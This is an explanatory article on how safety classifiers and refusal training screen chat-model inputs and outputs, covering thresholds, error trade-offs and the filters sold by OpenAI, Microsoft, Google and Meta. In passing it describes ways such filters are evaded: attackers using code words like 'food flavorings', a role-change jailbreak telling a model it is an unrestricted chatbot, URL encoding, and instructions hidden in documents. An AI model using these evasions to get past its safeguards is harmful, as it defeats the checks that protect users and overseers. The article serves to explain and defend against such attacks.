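# Safety classifiers on the inputs and outputs of chat models

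## What is a safety classifier, and how does it differ from training a model to refuse?

A safety classifier is a separately trained system that judges whether a message, an answer or a whole exchange breaks a policy. Companies that run chat assistants, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, place classifiers around the main model, which writes the answers. Some classifiers are small and return little more than a number. Others are language models themselves, known as guard models. When a classifier intervenes, it prevents the main model from answering, cuts off its answer, or has another model take over the request.

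The other common safeguard is refusal training. It changes the main model's weights, the numbers that determine what the model writes, so that the model declines harmful requests or limits its answers to them. The main model itself determines whether to refuse and writes the refusal. To a user, a refusal can look much the same as a classifier's block, and some companies' interfaces label blocks as refusals. But the two safeguards fail in different ways, and a company can fix one much faster than the other.

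Software that screens text for abuse is older than chatbots. In August 2022, OpenAI's *New and improved content moderation tooling* announced a free moderation endpoint that developers can use to check whether a text is sexual, hateful or violent, or promotes self-harm. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was built. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, from February 2025, were more narrowly aimed at jailbreaks (ways of prompting that get past safeguards) that draw weapons information out of a model already trained to refuse. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 86% of the jailbreaks in a synthetic test set worked on Claude alone, and 4.4% worked on Claude with classifiers. By November 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report (2025), developers were combining safeguards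 in training, at deployment and afterwards, so that the failure of any one would do less damage. In June 2026, Anthropic relied much more heavily on classifiers when it launched Claude Fable 5, using them to block almost every biology question, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

### One question on its way through a chat product

Suppose a nurse asks a chat assistant what dose of a common painkiller would kill an adult, because a patient has swallowed too many tablets. The nurse's request is harmless, but someone planning a poisoning could type the same words.

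An input classifier reads the prompt before the main model writes anything, and the prompt may include more than what the nurse typed. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks on Fable also cover memory, files, web search results and material from connected services. A toxicology handbook attached to the chat could therefore trigger a block even if the nurse's question alone would not.

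If the classifier flags nothing, the question goes through. Otherwise, the outcome depends on the product. In ChatGPT, OpenAI typically either warns the user about a possible policy violation or blocks the model from responding, according to its *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. On Fable, the usual outcome is a fallback, in which a less capable Claude model answers the blocked request. The user sees a notice, and the answer carries the name of the model that wrote it. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses, and they can edit the question or send it to the weaker model themselves. A few kinds of request, such as attempts to extract the model's reasoning, are blocked with no fallback.

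It is hard to predict which of these the nurse would meet. The taxonomy (list of harm categories) in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) includes instructions for self-harm, and a question about lethal doses could plausibly score in that category. On Fable, the difficulty is that the question is both toxicological and clinical. Toxicology is one of the subjects that still fall back, but Anthropic reworked its biology classifier in August 2026 to let more clinical questions through.

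If the classifier lets the nurse's question through, the main model writes the reply, and it has options that a classifier lacks. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes three that OpenAI trained into GPT-5. The model can answer directly, which here would mean giving the toxic range, the antidote and how soon to give it. It can answer in part, with the warning signs of an overdose and the advice to ring a poison centre, but no figures. Or it can refuse, briefly say why, and suggest somewhere better to ask. Refusing the nurse outright would be an over-refusal, which is when the main model refuses a harmless request.

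Chat products display an answer while the model is still writing it, so a check on the finished answer would come too late. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built an output classifier that estimates, at every token (a word or a piece of one), how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. Once the estimate exceeds a set value, the system stops the answer and cannot resume it. If the model gives the dangerous figures first and the antidote second, a nurse who asked for both may not see the antidote.

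An output classifier of this kind reads only the answer, so it can miss harmful content when a user asks the model to write in code words. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers had the model refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", which looks innocent to anyone who hasn't read the prompt. The paper replaces the output classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with its prompt and also works while the answer streams.

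The main model's role ends when its reply is delivered, but the classifier's verdict can affect the user after the conversation is over. OpenAI may prevent the user from sharing a flagged chat, and in rare cases it bans accounts for egregious behaviour. According to *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic may keep flagged chats for up to two years and classification scores for up to seven. Anthropic has also described how it could look more closely at users who repeatedly trigger its classifiers. The nurse is unlikely to draw that scrutiny with one question about one painkiller, but a toxicologist who asks such questions every day is more likely to.

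### How developers make each layer

Yuan and colleagues describe two stages in OpenAI's safety training for GPT-5. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the developers give a model a question along with the written safety policy for that kind of question, and collect its reasoning and answer. A second model judges the answers and discards the unsafe ones. The developers then train the main model to produce the same reasoning and answer from the question alone, so that it learns to apply the policy without being shown it.

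The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, and two scoring models rate each one for safety, *s*, and helpfulness, *h*, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

A complete set of instructions for poisoning someone has *s* = 0, so it gets a reward of 0 no matter how helpful it is. A bare "I can't help with that" is perfectly safe, but if its helpfulness is 0.1, its reward is only 0.1. A refusal that gives reasons and offers a sensible alternative might get 0.6. (The last two scores are invented to show that a more helpful refusal gets a higher reward.) Training adjusts the model's weights to make higher-reward responses more likely, and the model uses those same weights for other tasks, such as writing poems and debugging code.

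OpenAI's earlier method rewarded the model for complying or refusing according to the intent that the prompt implied. The results could be brittle. OpenAI's model o3 fully worked out a firing circuit for pyrotechnics when the prompt read like an engineering exercise, but refused a blunter request for the same numbers.

To build a classifier, a developer starts from a taxonomy and collects labelled examples of what does and doesn't belong in each category. Markov and colleagues took much of their material from OpenAI's own traffic and had people label it. Only 0.04% of the prompts they sampled included self-harm, so annotators working through a random sample would spend nearly all their time on harmless text. The team therefore used the current version of the classifier to pick what to label next, favouring texts that scored high or that it was most uncertain about. About 40% of the texts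 chosen this way needed at least one label, compared with 3.4% of randomly chosen ones. The finished classifier was a small GPT model with its usual output layer replaced by eight small scoring units, one for each category.

Anthropic's staff write a constitution, a set of plain-language rules on what is allowed and what is not. The rules allow recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Language models then generate the training examples from the constitution, so the method relies much less on collecting examples.

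Either way, the classifier produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it acts.

### What follows from the difference

To change how a model refuses, a developer has to retrain the main model and then check that nothing else about it has shifted. The developer can change a classifier without altering the main model. On 12 June 2026, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 after Amazon researchers found a way around its safeguards. By 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The biology classifier took longer because Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the constitution, generating new training data and retraining.

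Smaller changes can arrive within days. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable "What is protein?" the day after its launch triggered a switch to a weaker model, but that Fable answered the question normally by the time the article came out. An outsider couldn't tell whether the threshold had been changed, an exception added or the classifier retrained. Any of these changes means that users can't count on the behaviour they saw last week.

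A company can also sell one model with several sets of classifiers. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic also runs a programme that gives verified life scientists more permissive safeguards for biology. Refusal training, by contrast, changes the model's weights, so it affects every customer who uses them.

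With a classifier, the company gives up nuance. OpenAI's moderation model returns an overall flag, along with a flag and a score for each category, but no reasons. Anthropic's interface for developers provides a little more detail. In the example in Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a block comes with the category "cyber" and one stock sentence about enabling cyber harm. A guard model could write out its reasons, but a score is quicker to produce, which matters when the check runs on every message.

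A classifier also can't normally give part of an answer, except by cutting it off in the middle, which is unhelpful. For example, it can't keep the antidote and leave out the figures. Falling back to a weaker model reduces this problem somewhat, because the nurse still gets a full reply.

### Thresholds and errors

A classifier can make two kinds of mistake. It can flag something harmless, which is a false positive, or it can miss something harmful. Suppose it scores 10,000 requests between 0 and 1, and 100 of them are in fact harmful. With invented but not outlandish numbers, two possible thresholds might give these results:

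| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 95 | 70 |
| Harmful, missed | 5 | 30 |
| Harmless, flagged (false positives) | 297 | 99 |
| Harmless, passed | 9,603 | 9,801 |
| **Recall** (share of harmful requests flagged) | 95% | 70% |
| **False-positive rate** (share of harmless requests flagged) | 3% | 1% |
| **Flag rate** (share of all requests flagged) | 3.92% | 1.69% |

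Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 avoids needlessly blocking 198 people but lets 25 more harmful requests through. If the nurse's question scores 0.7, the lower threshold blocks it and the higher one allows it. The higher threshold also allows the same question from a poisoner, because an input classifier that receives only the text gives both requests the same score.

The flag rate is the easiest of the three to measure on live traffic because it doesn't require working out which requests were really harmful. For the same reason, it doesn't measure recall, so a classifier that never flags anything has a flag rate of zero even though it misses every harmful request.

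Choosing the threshold means judging which mistake is worse. For some of their tests, Cunningham and colleagues decided how much blocking was tolerable and set the threshold to match, so that the classifier would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. For Fable, Anthropic deliberately set its classifiers to catch requests that it knew were probably benign, because it judged missing a cyberattack or bioweapon to be far worse than annoying a user. It calls this zone the safety margin.

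The harm a false positive does also depends on what the system does after a flag. In one of the systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a first classifier that used little compute flagged roughly a tenth of all traffic. Blocking that much traffic would be intolerable, but a flag at that stage only sends the exchange to a slower and more accurate classifier, so the first one can use a low threshold.

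Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Reducing both requires a classifier that better distinguishes the two kinds of request. The classifier that Anthropic trained in June 2026 stopped the Amazon technique but produced more false positives in ordinary coding and debugging. In Anthropic's testing, its August update to the biology classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, which the company attributes partly to better separation of benign questions from dual-use ones (those that serve good and bad ends alike). That may well be right, and the company says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful content. But the drop in fallbacks reflects a lower flag rate, which a higher threshold on the old classifier would also have produced. Distinguishing the two explanations would require recall figures from before and after the change.

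## How do the filters that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google offer to developers work?

In ChatGPT and Claude, the company that makes the model also chooses the classifiers and sets their thresholds. Many other chat products come from developers who use someone else's model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google offer these developers ready-made classifiers, but with different amounts of control. OpenAI's moderation endpoint returns scores and doesn't block anything. Microsoft's filters on its Azure cloud block by default, and most customers can loosen them but not switch them off. Google's adjustable filters for its Gemini models are off unless the developer turns them on, although a few fixed protections always apply.

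### OpenAI's moderation endpoint

The endpoint accepts text and images but not audio, so a voice assistant would have to submit a transcript. The text might be a user's prompt, a model's answer, or a comment on a forum that has no chatbot.

OpenAI built the current moderation model, omni-moderation, on its chat model GPT-4o and released it in September 2024, according to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024). In June 2026, OpenAI was still describing that version as its moderation model, so developers may be using a classifier two years older than the chat model it checks. It sorts content into 13 categories, six of which also work on images:

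| Category | What it covers | Images |
|---|---|---|
| harassment | Harassing language towards any target | No |
| harassment/threatening | Harassment that includes violence or serious harm | No |
| hate | Hatred based on race, gender, religion, disability and similar traits | No |
| hate/threatening | Hate that includes violence or serious harm | No |
| illicit | Advice on committing illicit acts, such as how to shoplift | No |
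| illicit/violent | The same, with references to violence or getting a weapon | No |
| self-harm | Promoting, encouraging or depicting self-harm | Yes |
| self-harm/intent | Speakers who say they are harming themselves or intend to | Yes |
| self-harm/instructions | Encouragement to self-harm, or advice on how to do it | Yes |
| sexual | Content meant to arouse, or that promotes sexual services | Yes |
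| sexual/minors | Sexual content that includes someone under 18 | No |
| violence | Depictions of death, violence or injury | Yes |
| violence/graphic | The same in graphic detail | Yes |

An image sent without text always scores 0 in the seven text-only categories. A developer could easily mistake that 0 for a sign that the image is safe, and this mistake would be most serious in the category for sexual content involving minors. OpenAI tells developers not to send known or suspected child abuse images to this model. In November 2026, it released a separate classifier for such images, which approved organisations can use to decide which images a person should review first.

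The score for each category runs from 0 to 1 and expresses the model's confidence that the content belongs in that category. OpenAI says it calibrated the 2024 model's scores to match the real probability of a violation more closely. If the calibration were perfect, about 80 of every 100 texts that scored 0.8 for harassment would be harassment. The score doesn't measure how serious the harassment is. In OpenAI's sample output, a frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence. The score is correct, but a film archive would ignore it, while a children's app might hide the picture.

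The developer alone makes that decision. According to OpenAI's *Release Notes* (2026), developers have been able to request moderation scores in the same call that generates an answer since June 2026. Even if the nurse's question about a lethal dose scores 0.9 for self-harm instructions, the main model still writes its reply, and the developer's program receives the reply together with the score. If the program does nothing with the score, the user sees the reply.

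Developers who do act on the scores have several details to get right:

- If the product displays the answer while the model is writing it, the combined call returns scores only once the answer is complete, which is too late to stop it.
- A refusal can itself trigger a flag, because it may discuss the harmful thing that it declines to help with.
- If the moderation step fails, the result contains an error instead of scores, and the program needs a rule for what to do then.
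- OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model, so a threshold that works today may need adjusting later. In 2024 the company said that scores would be much more consistent between future versions, but its current guide still warns about recalibration.

### How OpenAI trained its moderation model

Some kinds of harmful text were too rare for labelling real prompts to produce enough examples, so Markov and colleagues also had GPT-3 write some. One prompt asked for a forum post in which a teenage girl wrote about a friend's self-harm. The post had to include the word "camera" and avoid the phrase "self-harm". The random details made the examples more varied, and banning the obvious phrase presumably kept the classifier from relying on it.

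The team also used synthetic text to correct a bias. Earlier versions of the classifier had labelled the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence, although it expresses no opinion. The team wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the gap with either a demographic group, which made the sentence hateful, or an object such as "black blanket", which made it harmless. Markov and colleagues think the contrast taught the model that neither a group's name nor a negative adjective is hateful by itself. After they added 69,000 of these examples, the average AUPRC on hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551.

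AUPRC stands for the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. In the invented example in the previous section, a threshold of 0.5 flagged 95 harmful requests and 297 harmless ones, so precision was 95 / 392, or 24%, at a recall of 95%. At a threshold of 0.9, precision rose to 70 / 169, or 41%, and recall fell to 70%. The curve plots precision against recall for every possible threshold. A perfect classifier gets an AUPRC of 1. One that scores items at random gets roughly the share of harmful items in the test set, which would be 0.01 in that example.

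The AUPRC of 0.551 was a clear improvement on 0.417, but precision still fell well short of perfect at many thresholds. The score doesn't mean that the classifier was right 55% of the time. More synthetic text didn't always help, and performance got worse when the team added a set of unchecked machine-written examples twice the size of its labelled dataset.

Those results come from an older version of the model. For omni-moderation, OpenAI reports an AUPRC of 0.790 on hate, 0.950 on sexual content and 0.637 on threatening harassment, its weakest category. The old and new hate figures may come from different test sets, so the difference between them is only a rough guide to progress. Scores are also hard to compare across categories, because the AUPRC baseline depends on how common each kind of content is in the test. OpenAI ran these tests when it released the model in 2024 and says they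 don't cover more recent datasets.

Omni-moderation's other main improvement was in languages besides English. It outperformed the previous model in 98% of the 40 languages OpenAI tested, and its scores in Spanish, Chinese and several other languages exceeded the previous model's score in English. The largest gain was in Telugu, where performance rose 6.4-fold, which suggests that the previous model was of little use to Telugu speakers.

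### Azure's content filters

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's and other models through Azure, with its filters included. The company now calls a set of filter settings a "guardrail". Classifiers run the same kinds of checks on the prompt and the model's answer.

The main filters cover four categories: hate and fairness, sexual content, violence, and self-harm. Hate and fairness includes bullying and harassment as well as attacks on groups, and self-harm includes eating disorders. In each category, the classifiers assign a severity level of safe, low, medium or high.

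Microsoft defines each level and gives a sample sentence for it. For violence, "Thanks, I had a blast! You are the bomb!" is rated safe, and a plan to blow up a hospital is rated high. Violent scenes in fiction are usually rated low if they don't glorify violence, while threats are rated medium. The nurse's question could be rated either safe or high for self-harm, because Microsoft counts medical content and first-aid tips as safe but methods of suicide as high.

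The developer chooses the level at which blocking starts:

| Setting | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low, medium and high severity | Safe |
| Medium (default) | Medium and high severity | Safe and low severity |
| High | High severity | Safe, low and medium severity |

"Low" is the strictest of the three settings because it blocks even mildly harmful content. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* describes it that way, but Microsoft's overview of guardrails labels Low the least restrictive setting and High the most restrictive. A developer who relied on the overview and chose Low to reduce false positives would get more of them.

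Prompts and answers have separate settings. A service for abuse survivors could set the violence filter to High for prompts, so that users can describe what happened to them, and to Low for answers, so that the model doesn't add violent detail.

Checking the answer also makes up for a gap in the prompt filter. According to Microsoft, the four harm filters check only the user's latest message in a chat. Suppose a user names a painkiller in one message and asks "How much would be fatal?" in the next. The prompt filter then checks only the second message, which doesn't mention the drug, but the answer will probably make the subject clear.

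#### Extra detectors

Azure also has several detectors that return yes or no instead of a severity level. The one for user prompt attacks, which is on by default, looks for jailbreaks. In one of Microsoft's examples, the user tells the model that it is now a chatbot named Yendys with no limitations. In another, the user wants to talk only in URL encoding, which writes characters as codes and could hide the content from a filter.

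A second detector looks for indirect attacks, in which someone hides instructions in a document or email that the model will read. It is off by default, and it works only if the developer marks where each document begins and ends. This default is awkward for a product that reads its users' email, because the detector can help only if the developer already knows about the risk.

Two more detectors, both on by default, check answers for protected material: one for known text such as song lyrics and recipes, the other for code that matches public repositories. These protect copyright more than they protect the user. Detectors for personal information and for claims that the supplied sources don't support are in preview and off by default. For models that generate images, Microsoft also checks prompts for public figures, deceptive pictures of political candidates, and well-known characters.

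For agents, which can use tools such as search or email, Microsoft is also previewing checks on what the model sends to a tool and what comes back. An agent's own guardrail replaces the one attached to its model. If the agent's guardrail has no violence check on tool calls, nothing scans them for violence, even if the model's guardrail has that check. Each checkpoint adds roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds of delay, which gives developers a reason to leave some out.

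#### Who can change the filters, and when they fail

Within a customer's organisation, only people with an account owner's permissions can change a guardrail. Any customer can move the four harm filters between Low, Medium and High, and turn the detectors for jailbreaks and protected material on or off. Customers need Microsoft's approval to switch the harm filters off or to have them label content without blocking it. Only "managed customers" may apply, and Microsoft says it is currently not possible to become one.

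*Azure OpenAI API* (Bell, 2026), a post on Microsoft's support forum, describes a startup whose work involves sensitive material. In spring 2026, Azure blocked a prompt that Bell considered harmless, even though the startup had set its filters to block only high-severity content. Azure still blocked the prompt after the team removed anything that could be misread. Microsoft rejected the startup's application to modify the filters, giving the reason as "Unmanaged", and said it wasn't accepting applications for managed status. This is one customer's account and it doesn't include the prompt, so readers can't judge whether the block was a mistake. But the refusal fits Microsoft's published rules, which give a startup in this position no way to switch the filters off.

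Microsoft's service can also skip filtering when the customer hasn't chosen to. If the filtering system is down or takes too long, the request goes through unfiltered, and the result includes an error message about the failure. Microsoft prioritizes keeping the service running over checking every answer. A developer who would rather show nothing than an unchecked answer has to detect and handle that error.

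Microsoft trained and tested its text filters for the four harm categories on English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. It says the filters can work in many other languages but that quality may vary, and it leaves the testing to the customer.

### Gemini's safety filters

Google's adjustable filters also check both prompts and answers. The four main categories are harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content (content that promotes or helps with dangerous activities). Google's *Safety settings*, the current guide to the Gemini API, lists a fifth filter for prompts designed to get around the others. For some models and regions, Google also offers a filter for content that could mislead voters.

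The filters rate the probability that content is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high. For each category, the developer can choose "Block few", which blocks only content rated high, "Block some", which blocks content rated medium or high, or "Block most", which blocks content rated low or above. The developer can also turn the filter off without approval, and can use different settings for each request. For example, a video game studio might relax the filter for dangerous content so that its characters can talk about explosives.

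Google warns developers that content with a high probability of being unsafe isn't necessarily seriously harmful. In its example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", even though most people would consider the second sentence more violent.

#### How the default changed

In July 2024, Google blocked content by default if it had a medium or high probability of being unsafe. Developers using AI Studio, its website for trying out models, could adjust the filters but couldn't turn them off.

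On 24 September 2024, Google released new versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash and stopped applying the filters to them by default, so that developers could choose what suited them. *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits* (Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick, 2024) also said that the models themselves refused less often, and that Google was still upholding its safety policies.

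The change reached other models gradually. In November 2025, Google's default was still "Block some" for most models and "Block none" for newer stable ones. The default is now "Off" for Gemini 2.5 and later models. Neither "Block none" nor "Off" blocks anything, but "Block none" still returns the filters' ratings of the content. With "Off", developers get no ratings, so they have no easy way to find out what the filters would have caught.

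Google says its filters are off by default because its models are safe enough by themselves for most purposes. It now relies mainly on training to prevent insults, hate speech and sexual content, which Microsoft's default filters are meant to block. Google may be right that its models rarely produce such content unprompted, but a filter that is off can't help when someone gets past the training. Developers who never open the settings may not know that the filter exists.

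Google's *Safety and content filters*, the guide for customers of its cloud platform, gives "Off" as the default for recent models, but an outdated code example further down gives the default as medium. Developers who care about the setting are better off choosing it explicitly.

#### What developers can't turn off

Some protections always apply, but Google's guides describe them differently. In the Gemini API guide, Google says they cover "core harms" and gives only one example, content that endangers children. The guide for cloud customers describes fixed filters for child sexual abuse material and personal information. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, written for developers of mobile and web apps, also mentions cyberattacks and dangerous weapons.

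These descriptions don't strictly contradict one another, since two of them give only examples. But they leave unclear what protection remains if a developer turns off every adjustable filter and a user asks Gemini for help with a cyberattack. There may be a separate classifier that would block the request, or only the model's own training. Google calls these protections "built-in", which could describe either.

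Google also ties each version of the adjustable filters to a version of the model. On its cloud platform, it doesn't update the filters for models it has already released. This makes the filters more predictable than OpenAI's moderation endpoint, where the scores can shift when OpenAI changes the model behind it. But developers have to wait for a new model from Google to get better filters.

### Severity against probability

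Microsoft's filters grade how bad something is, and OpenAI's scores and the Gemini API's ratings express how likely it is to be bad at all. To see why this matters, compare two messages that a user might send:

1. "I hate you! You are so stupid."
2. "You shouldn't walk home alone tonight."

The first message is certainly an insult, but a mild one. The second is most likely advice from a friend, but from a stalker it would be a grave threat. Suppose a well-calibrated classifier gives the first a 0.95 probability of being harassment and the second a 0.20 probability of being a threat. Both probabilities are invented, as is the second message's high severity in the last row of the table. The first message's low severity comes from Microsoft, which uses that message as its example of low-severity hate.

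| Service and setting | The insult | The possible threat |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Scores 0.95 for harassment; the developer decides | Scores 0.20 for threatening harassment; the developer decides |
| Azure, default | Low severity, so allowed | Allowed if graded as advice, blocked if graded as a threat |
| Gemini API, default | Filter off, so allowed | Filter off, so allowed |
| Gemini API, "Block some" | High probability, so blocked | Negligible probability, so allowed |
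| Google Cloud, medium threshold on both scores | High probability, so blocked | High severity, so blocked |

With "Block some", the Gemini API blocks the insult and allows the possible threat. A stricter setting might not block it either, because in one of Google's sample outputs even a probability score of 0.23 counts as negligible. Yet the possible threat is arguably more important to catch. If a real threat does 50 times as much harm as a mild insult, the expected harm is 0.20 × 50 = 10 for the possible threat and 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 for the insult.

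Azure handles the insult more sensibly, at least for a product whose users can cope with some rudeness. The possible threat is harder because the classifier has to settle on one reading before it can grade the message. It would grade advice as safe, but Microsoft's definitions make a threat at least medium, which the default setting blocks. The scale has no level for a message that is probably harmless but possibly very harmful. Developers can't find such cases in the results either, since Azure reports severity without any measure of confidence.

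The boundaries between Microsoft's four severity levels can also be unclear. Its definition of medium-severity hate includes insults, but Microsoft rates its sample insult as low. A developer therefore can't tell from the definitions alone whether a slightly harsher insult would get through.

Google's cloud platform provides both a probability score and a severity score. Google acknowledges that one can be high while the other is low, as with friendly insults, which are high in probability but low in severity. The platform's default method, confusingly called "severity", blocks content if either score reaches the threshold. This catches a possible threat that scores low on probability but high on severity, but it also blocks everything that the probability score alone would have blocked, including the friendly insult. It will also block some harmless discussions of violent subjects, because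 they can score high on severity even when they are unlikely to be unsafe.

Developers who want to allow banter and stop threats need a rule that weighs the two scores against each other. On Google's cloud, they can write one by choosing "Block none" and using the returned scores, but Google doesn't offer that setting to every customer for its stable models. Customers who use the web console have even less choice because its filters use only probability.

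OpenAI's endpoint has no severity score, but its subcategories partly make up for that. Markov and colleagues created them because a call to kill everyone in a group is much worse than calling the group dishonest. A developer can set a different threshold for each subcategory. For example, a program could send anything above 0.15 for threatening harassment to a human reviewer, and ignore ordinary harassment unless it scores above 0.98. With the invented scores above, the reviewer would see the message about walking home, and the insult would go through. The low threshold would also send the reviewer a lot of friendly advice, so this works only if someone has time to read it.

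Even a well-calibrated score only predicts whether a text fits the category, not whether anyone means harm. Under the labelling rules that Markov and colleagues used, "I will kill you" counts as violence, although they acknowledge that it might be acceptable in fiction. A classifier working as OpenAI trained it could therefore give a high violence score to a villain's line in a novel.

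## How does Llama Guard classify a conversation?

OpenAI, Microsoft and Google run their filters on their own servers, and each company uses its own list of categories. Meta instead publishes Llama Guard, a guard model that developers can download, run on their own machines and supply with their own list. Inan, Upasani and colleagues introduced the first version in *Llama Guard* (2023). They objected that the moderation tools of the time each enforced one fixed policy and didn't distinguish what a user asks from what a model answers.

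### From prompt to verdict

Llama Guard is a language model, so it takes in a text and writes a continuation. For each check, the developer's program fills in a template with the task, the harm categories, the conversation and the format of the verdict. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* includes a harmless example. Without its images, and with the wording shortened, the filled-in template comes to this:

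| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | Check the assistant's messages for unsafe content in the categories below. |
| Categories | S1: Violent Crimes. S2: Non-Violent Crimes. (And so on, up to S14.) |
| Conversation | The user asks what colour an apple is, and the assistant answers that it's red. The user then asks about the sky, and the assistant answers that it's blue. |
| Format | Judge only the assistant's last message. Write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line. If unsafe, list the codes of the broken categories on the second. |
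| **Llama Guard's output** | safe |

If the last answer had helped with both a violent and a non-violent crime, the output would be "unsafe", followed by "S1,S2" on the next line.

The developer checks a user's message by naming the user in the task and leaving the answer out of the conversation. To check an answer, the developer has to include the user's message too, so Llama Guard is an exchange classifier in that role. The two checks can give different results. In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user's question about how to buy a tiger in America is safe, but the assistant's suggestion to steal one from a zoo counts as criminal planning.

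Like Azure's prompt filter, Llama Guard classifies only the user's latest message, but its template also includes earlier messages as context, such as one that names the painkiller the user is asking about.

The verdict also comes with a score. Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Llama Guard's score is the probability it assigns to "unsafe" as the first word. Developers can choose a threshold for this score and flag any message that exceeds it, instead of relying on the word alone. For example, if "unsafe" gets 0.3 and "safe" gets nearly all the rest, Llama Guard will normally write "safe", but a developer who has set the threshold at 0.25 would still flag the message.

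This score covers all the listed categories together. To get a score for one category, Inan and colleagues put only that category in the template and ran the model again. Scoring 14 categories this way takes 14 runs, whereas OpenAI's moderation endpoint returns a score for every category at once.

### How the model learns to follow the list

Inan and colleagues started from the smallest Llama 2 model, which has 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They took opening messages from a dataset that Anthropic had collected to study harmlessness, and had a Llama model write new answers, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's red team, which usually attacks models to find their weaknesses, labelled each message and each answer separately. This produced 13,997 pairs. The researchers used three quarters of them for training and the rest for testing.

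A model trained on these pairs alone might learn to write "unsafe" about anything unpleasant, whatever categories were listed. To prevent this, the team removed categories that the text didn't violate from some examples and kept the label the same. In other examples, they removed every category that the text did violate and changed the label to "safe". A request for help with arson could then be labelled unsafe when the list included criminal planning, and safe when it didn't. The team also shuffled the category numbers so that the model couldn't memorise that number 3 meant criminal planning.

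### Changing the taxonomy

The first Llama Guard had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and other criminal planning. Meta's current list has 14 and draws on the hazard taxonomy of MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks.

| Code | Category | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Violent crimes | Terrorism, murder, assault, cruelty to animals |
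| S2 | Non-violent crimes | Fraud, burglary, drug trafficking, hacking |
| S3 | Sex crimes | Human trafficking, sexual assault, harassment |
| S4 | Child exploitation | Child nudity and the sexual abuse of children |
| S5 | Defamation | Damaging falsehoods about a living person |
| S6 | Specialised advice | Financial, medical or legal advice |
| S7 | Privacy | Sensitive information about private individuals |
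| S8 | Intellectual property | Content that violates other people's rights |
| S9 | Indiscriminate weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, high-yield explosives |
| S10 | Hate | Hatred or negative stereotypes based on protected traits |
| S11 | Self-harm | Suicide, self-injury, disordered eating |
| S12 | Sexual content | Nude adults, erotic descriptions |
| S13 | Elections | False information about how, when or where to vote |
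| S14 | Code interpreter abuse | Using a model's code tools to attack the system they run on |

A hospital would probably delete S6 first, since a correct answer to the nurse about the antidote is specialised medical advice. This only requires removing a line from the template, not retraining the model. The self-harm category, S11, is harder to adapt because the hospital wants to keep it, but a toxic dose could count as content that enables suicide. The hospital could reword S11 to allow dosing information for clinicians, although Llama Guard can't check whether the person asking is one.

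How well Llama Guard applies a new set of categories depends on how closely it follows the new wording in its template. Inan and colleagues tested it on 1,680 prompts that OpenAI had labelled under its own taxonomy. With its original categories, Llama Guard had an AUPRC of 0.837. Putting OpenAI's categories in the template raised that to 0.847, and adding descriptions with two to four examples per category raised it to 0.872. OpenAI's own moderation endpoint, trained on similar data, scored 0.856.

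That is a good result for a model that had never trained on OpenAI's policy, but Llama Guard achieved most of that score with its original list of categories. The new category names added only 0.010, while the descriptions and examples added 0.025, so a developer who rewrites the taxonomy should include examples. The test also covered only whether Llama Guard could identify unsafe prompts. Scores were lower when it had to pick the right category, partly because its training hadn't separated hate, calls for violence and violence itself. Applying different rules to different categories would therefore be less reliable than applying one rule to all of them.

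Developers can also train the model further. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, Llama Guard needed only a fifth of the training data to match a plain Llama 2 model trained on all of it.

### The versions since 2023

| Version | Year | Parameters | What it reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 2023 | 7 billion | Text (trained on English) |
| Llama Guard 2 | 2024 | 8 billion | Text |
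| Llama Guard 3 | 2024 | 1 billion or 8 billion | Text in eight languages |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 2024 | 11 billion | Text with images |
| Llama Guard 4 | 2025 | 12 billion | Text with images |

Llama Guard 3 supports eight languages, according to Mozilla.ai's guide *Llama Guard*: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. Llama Guard 4, which Meta calls its latest version, runs on a single graphics processor and can replace the 8-billion- and 11-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 3. The smallest version of Llama Guard 3 remains useful on devices with little computing power.

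Llama Guard 4 classifies an image only together with text, and Meta advises that the text be in English. It doesn't support images made by generative AI, so a developer whose assistant generates images needs another way to check them.

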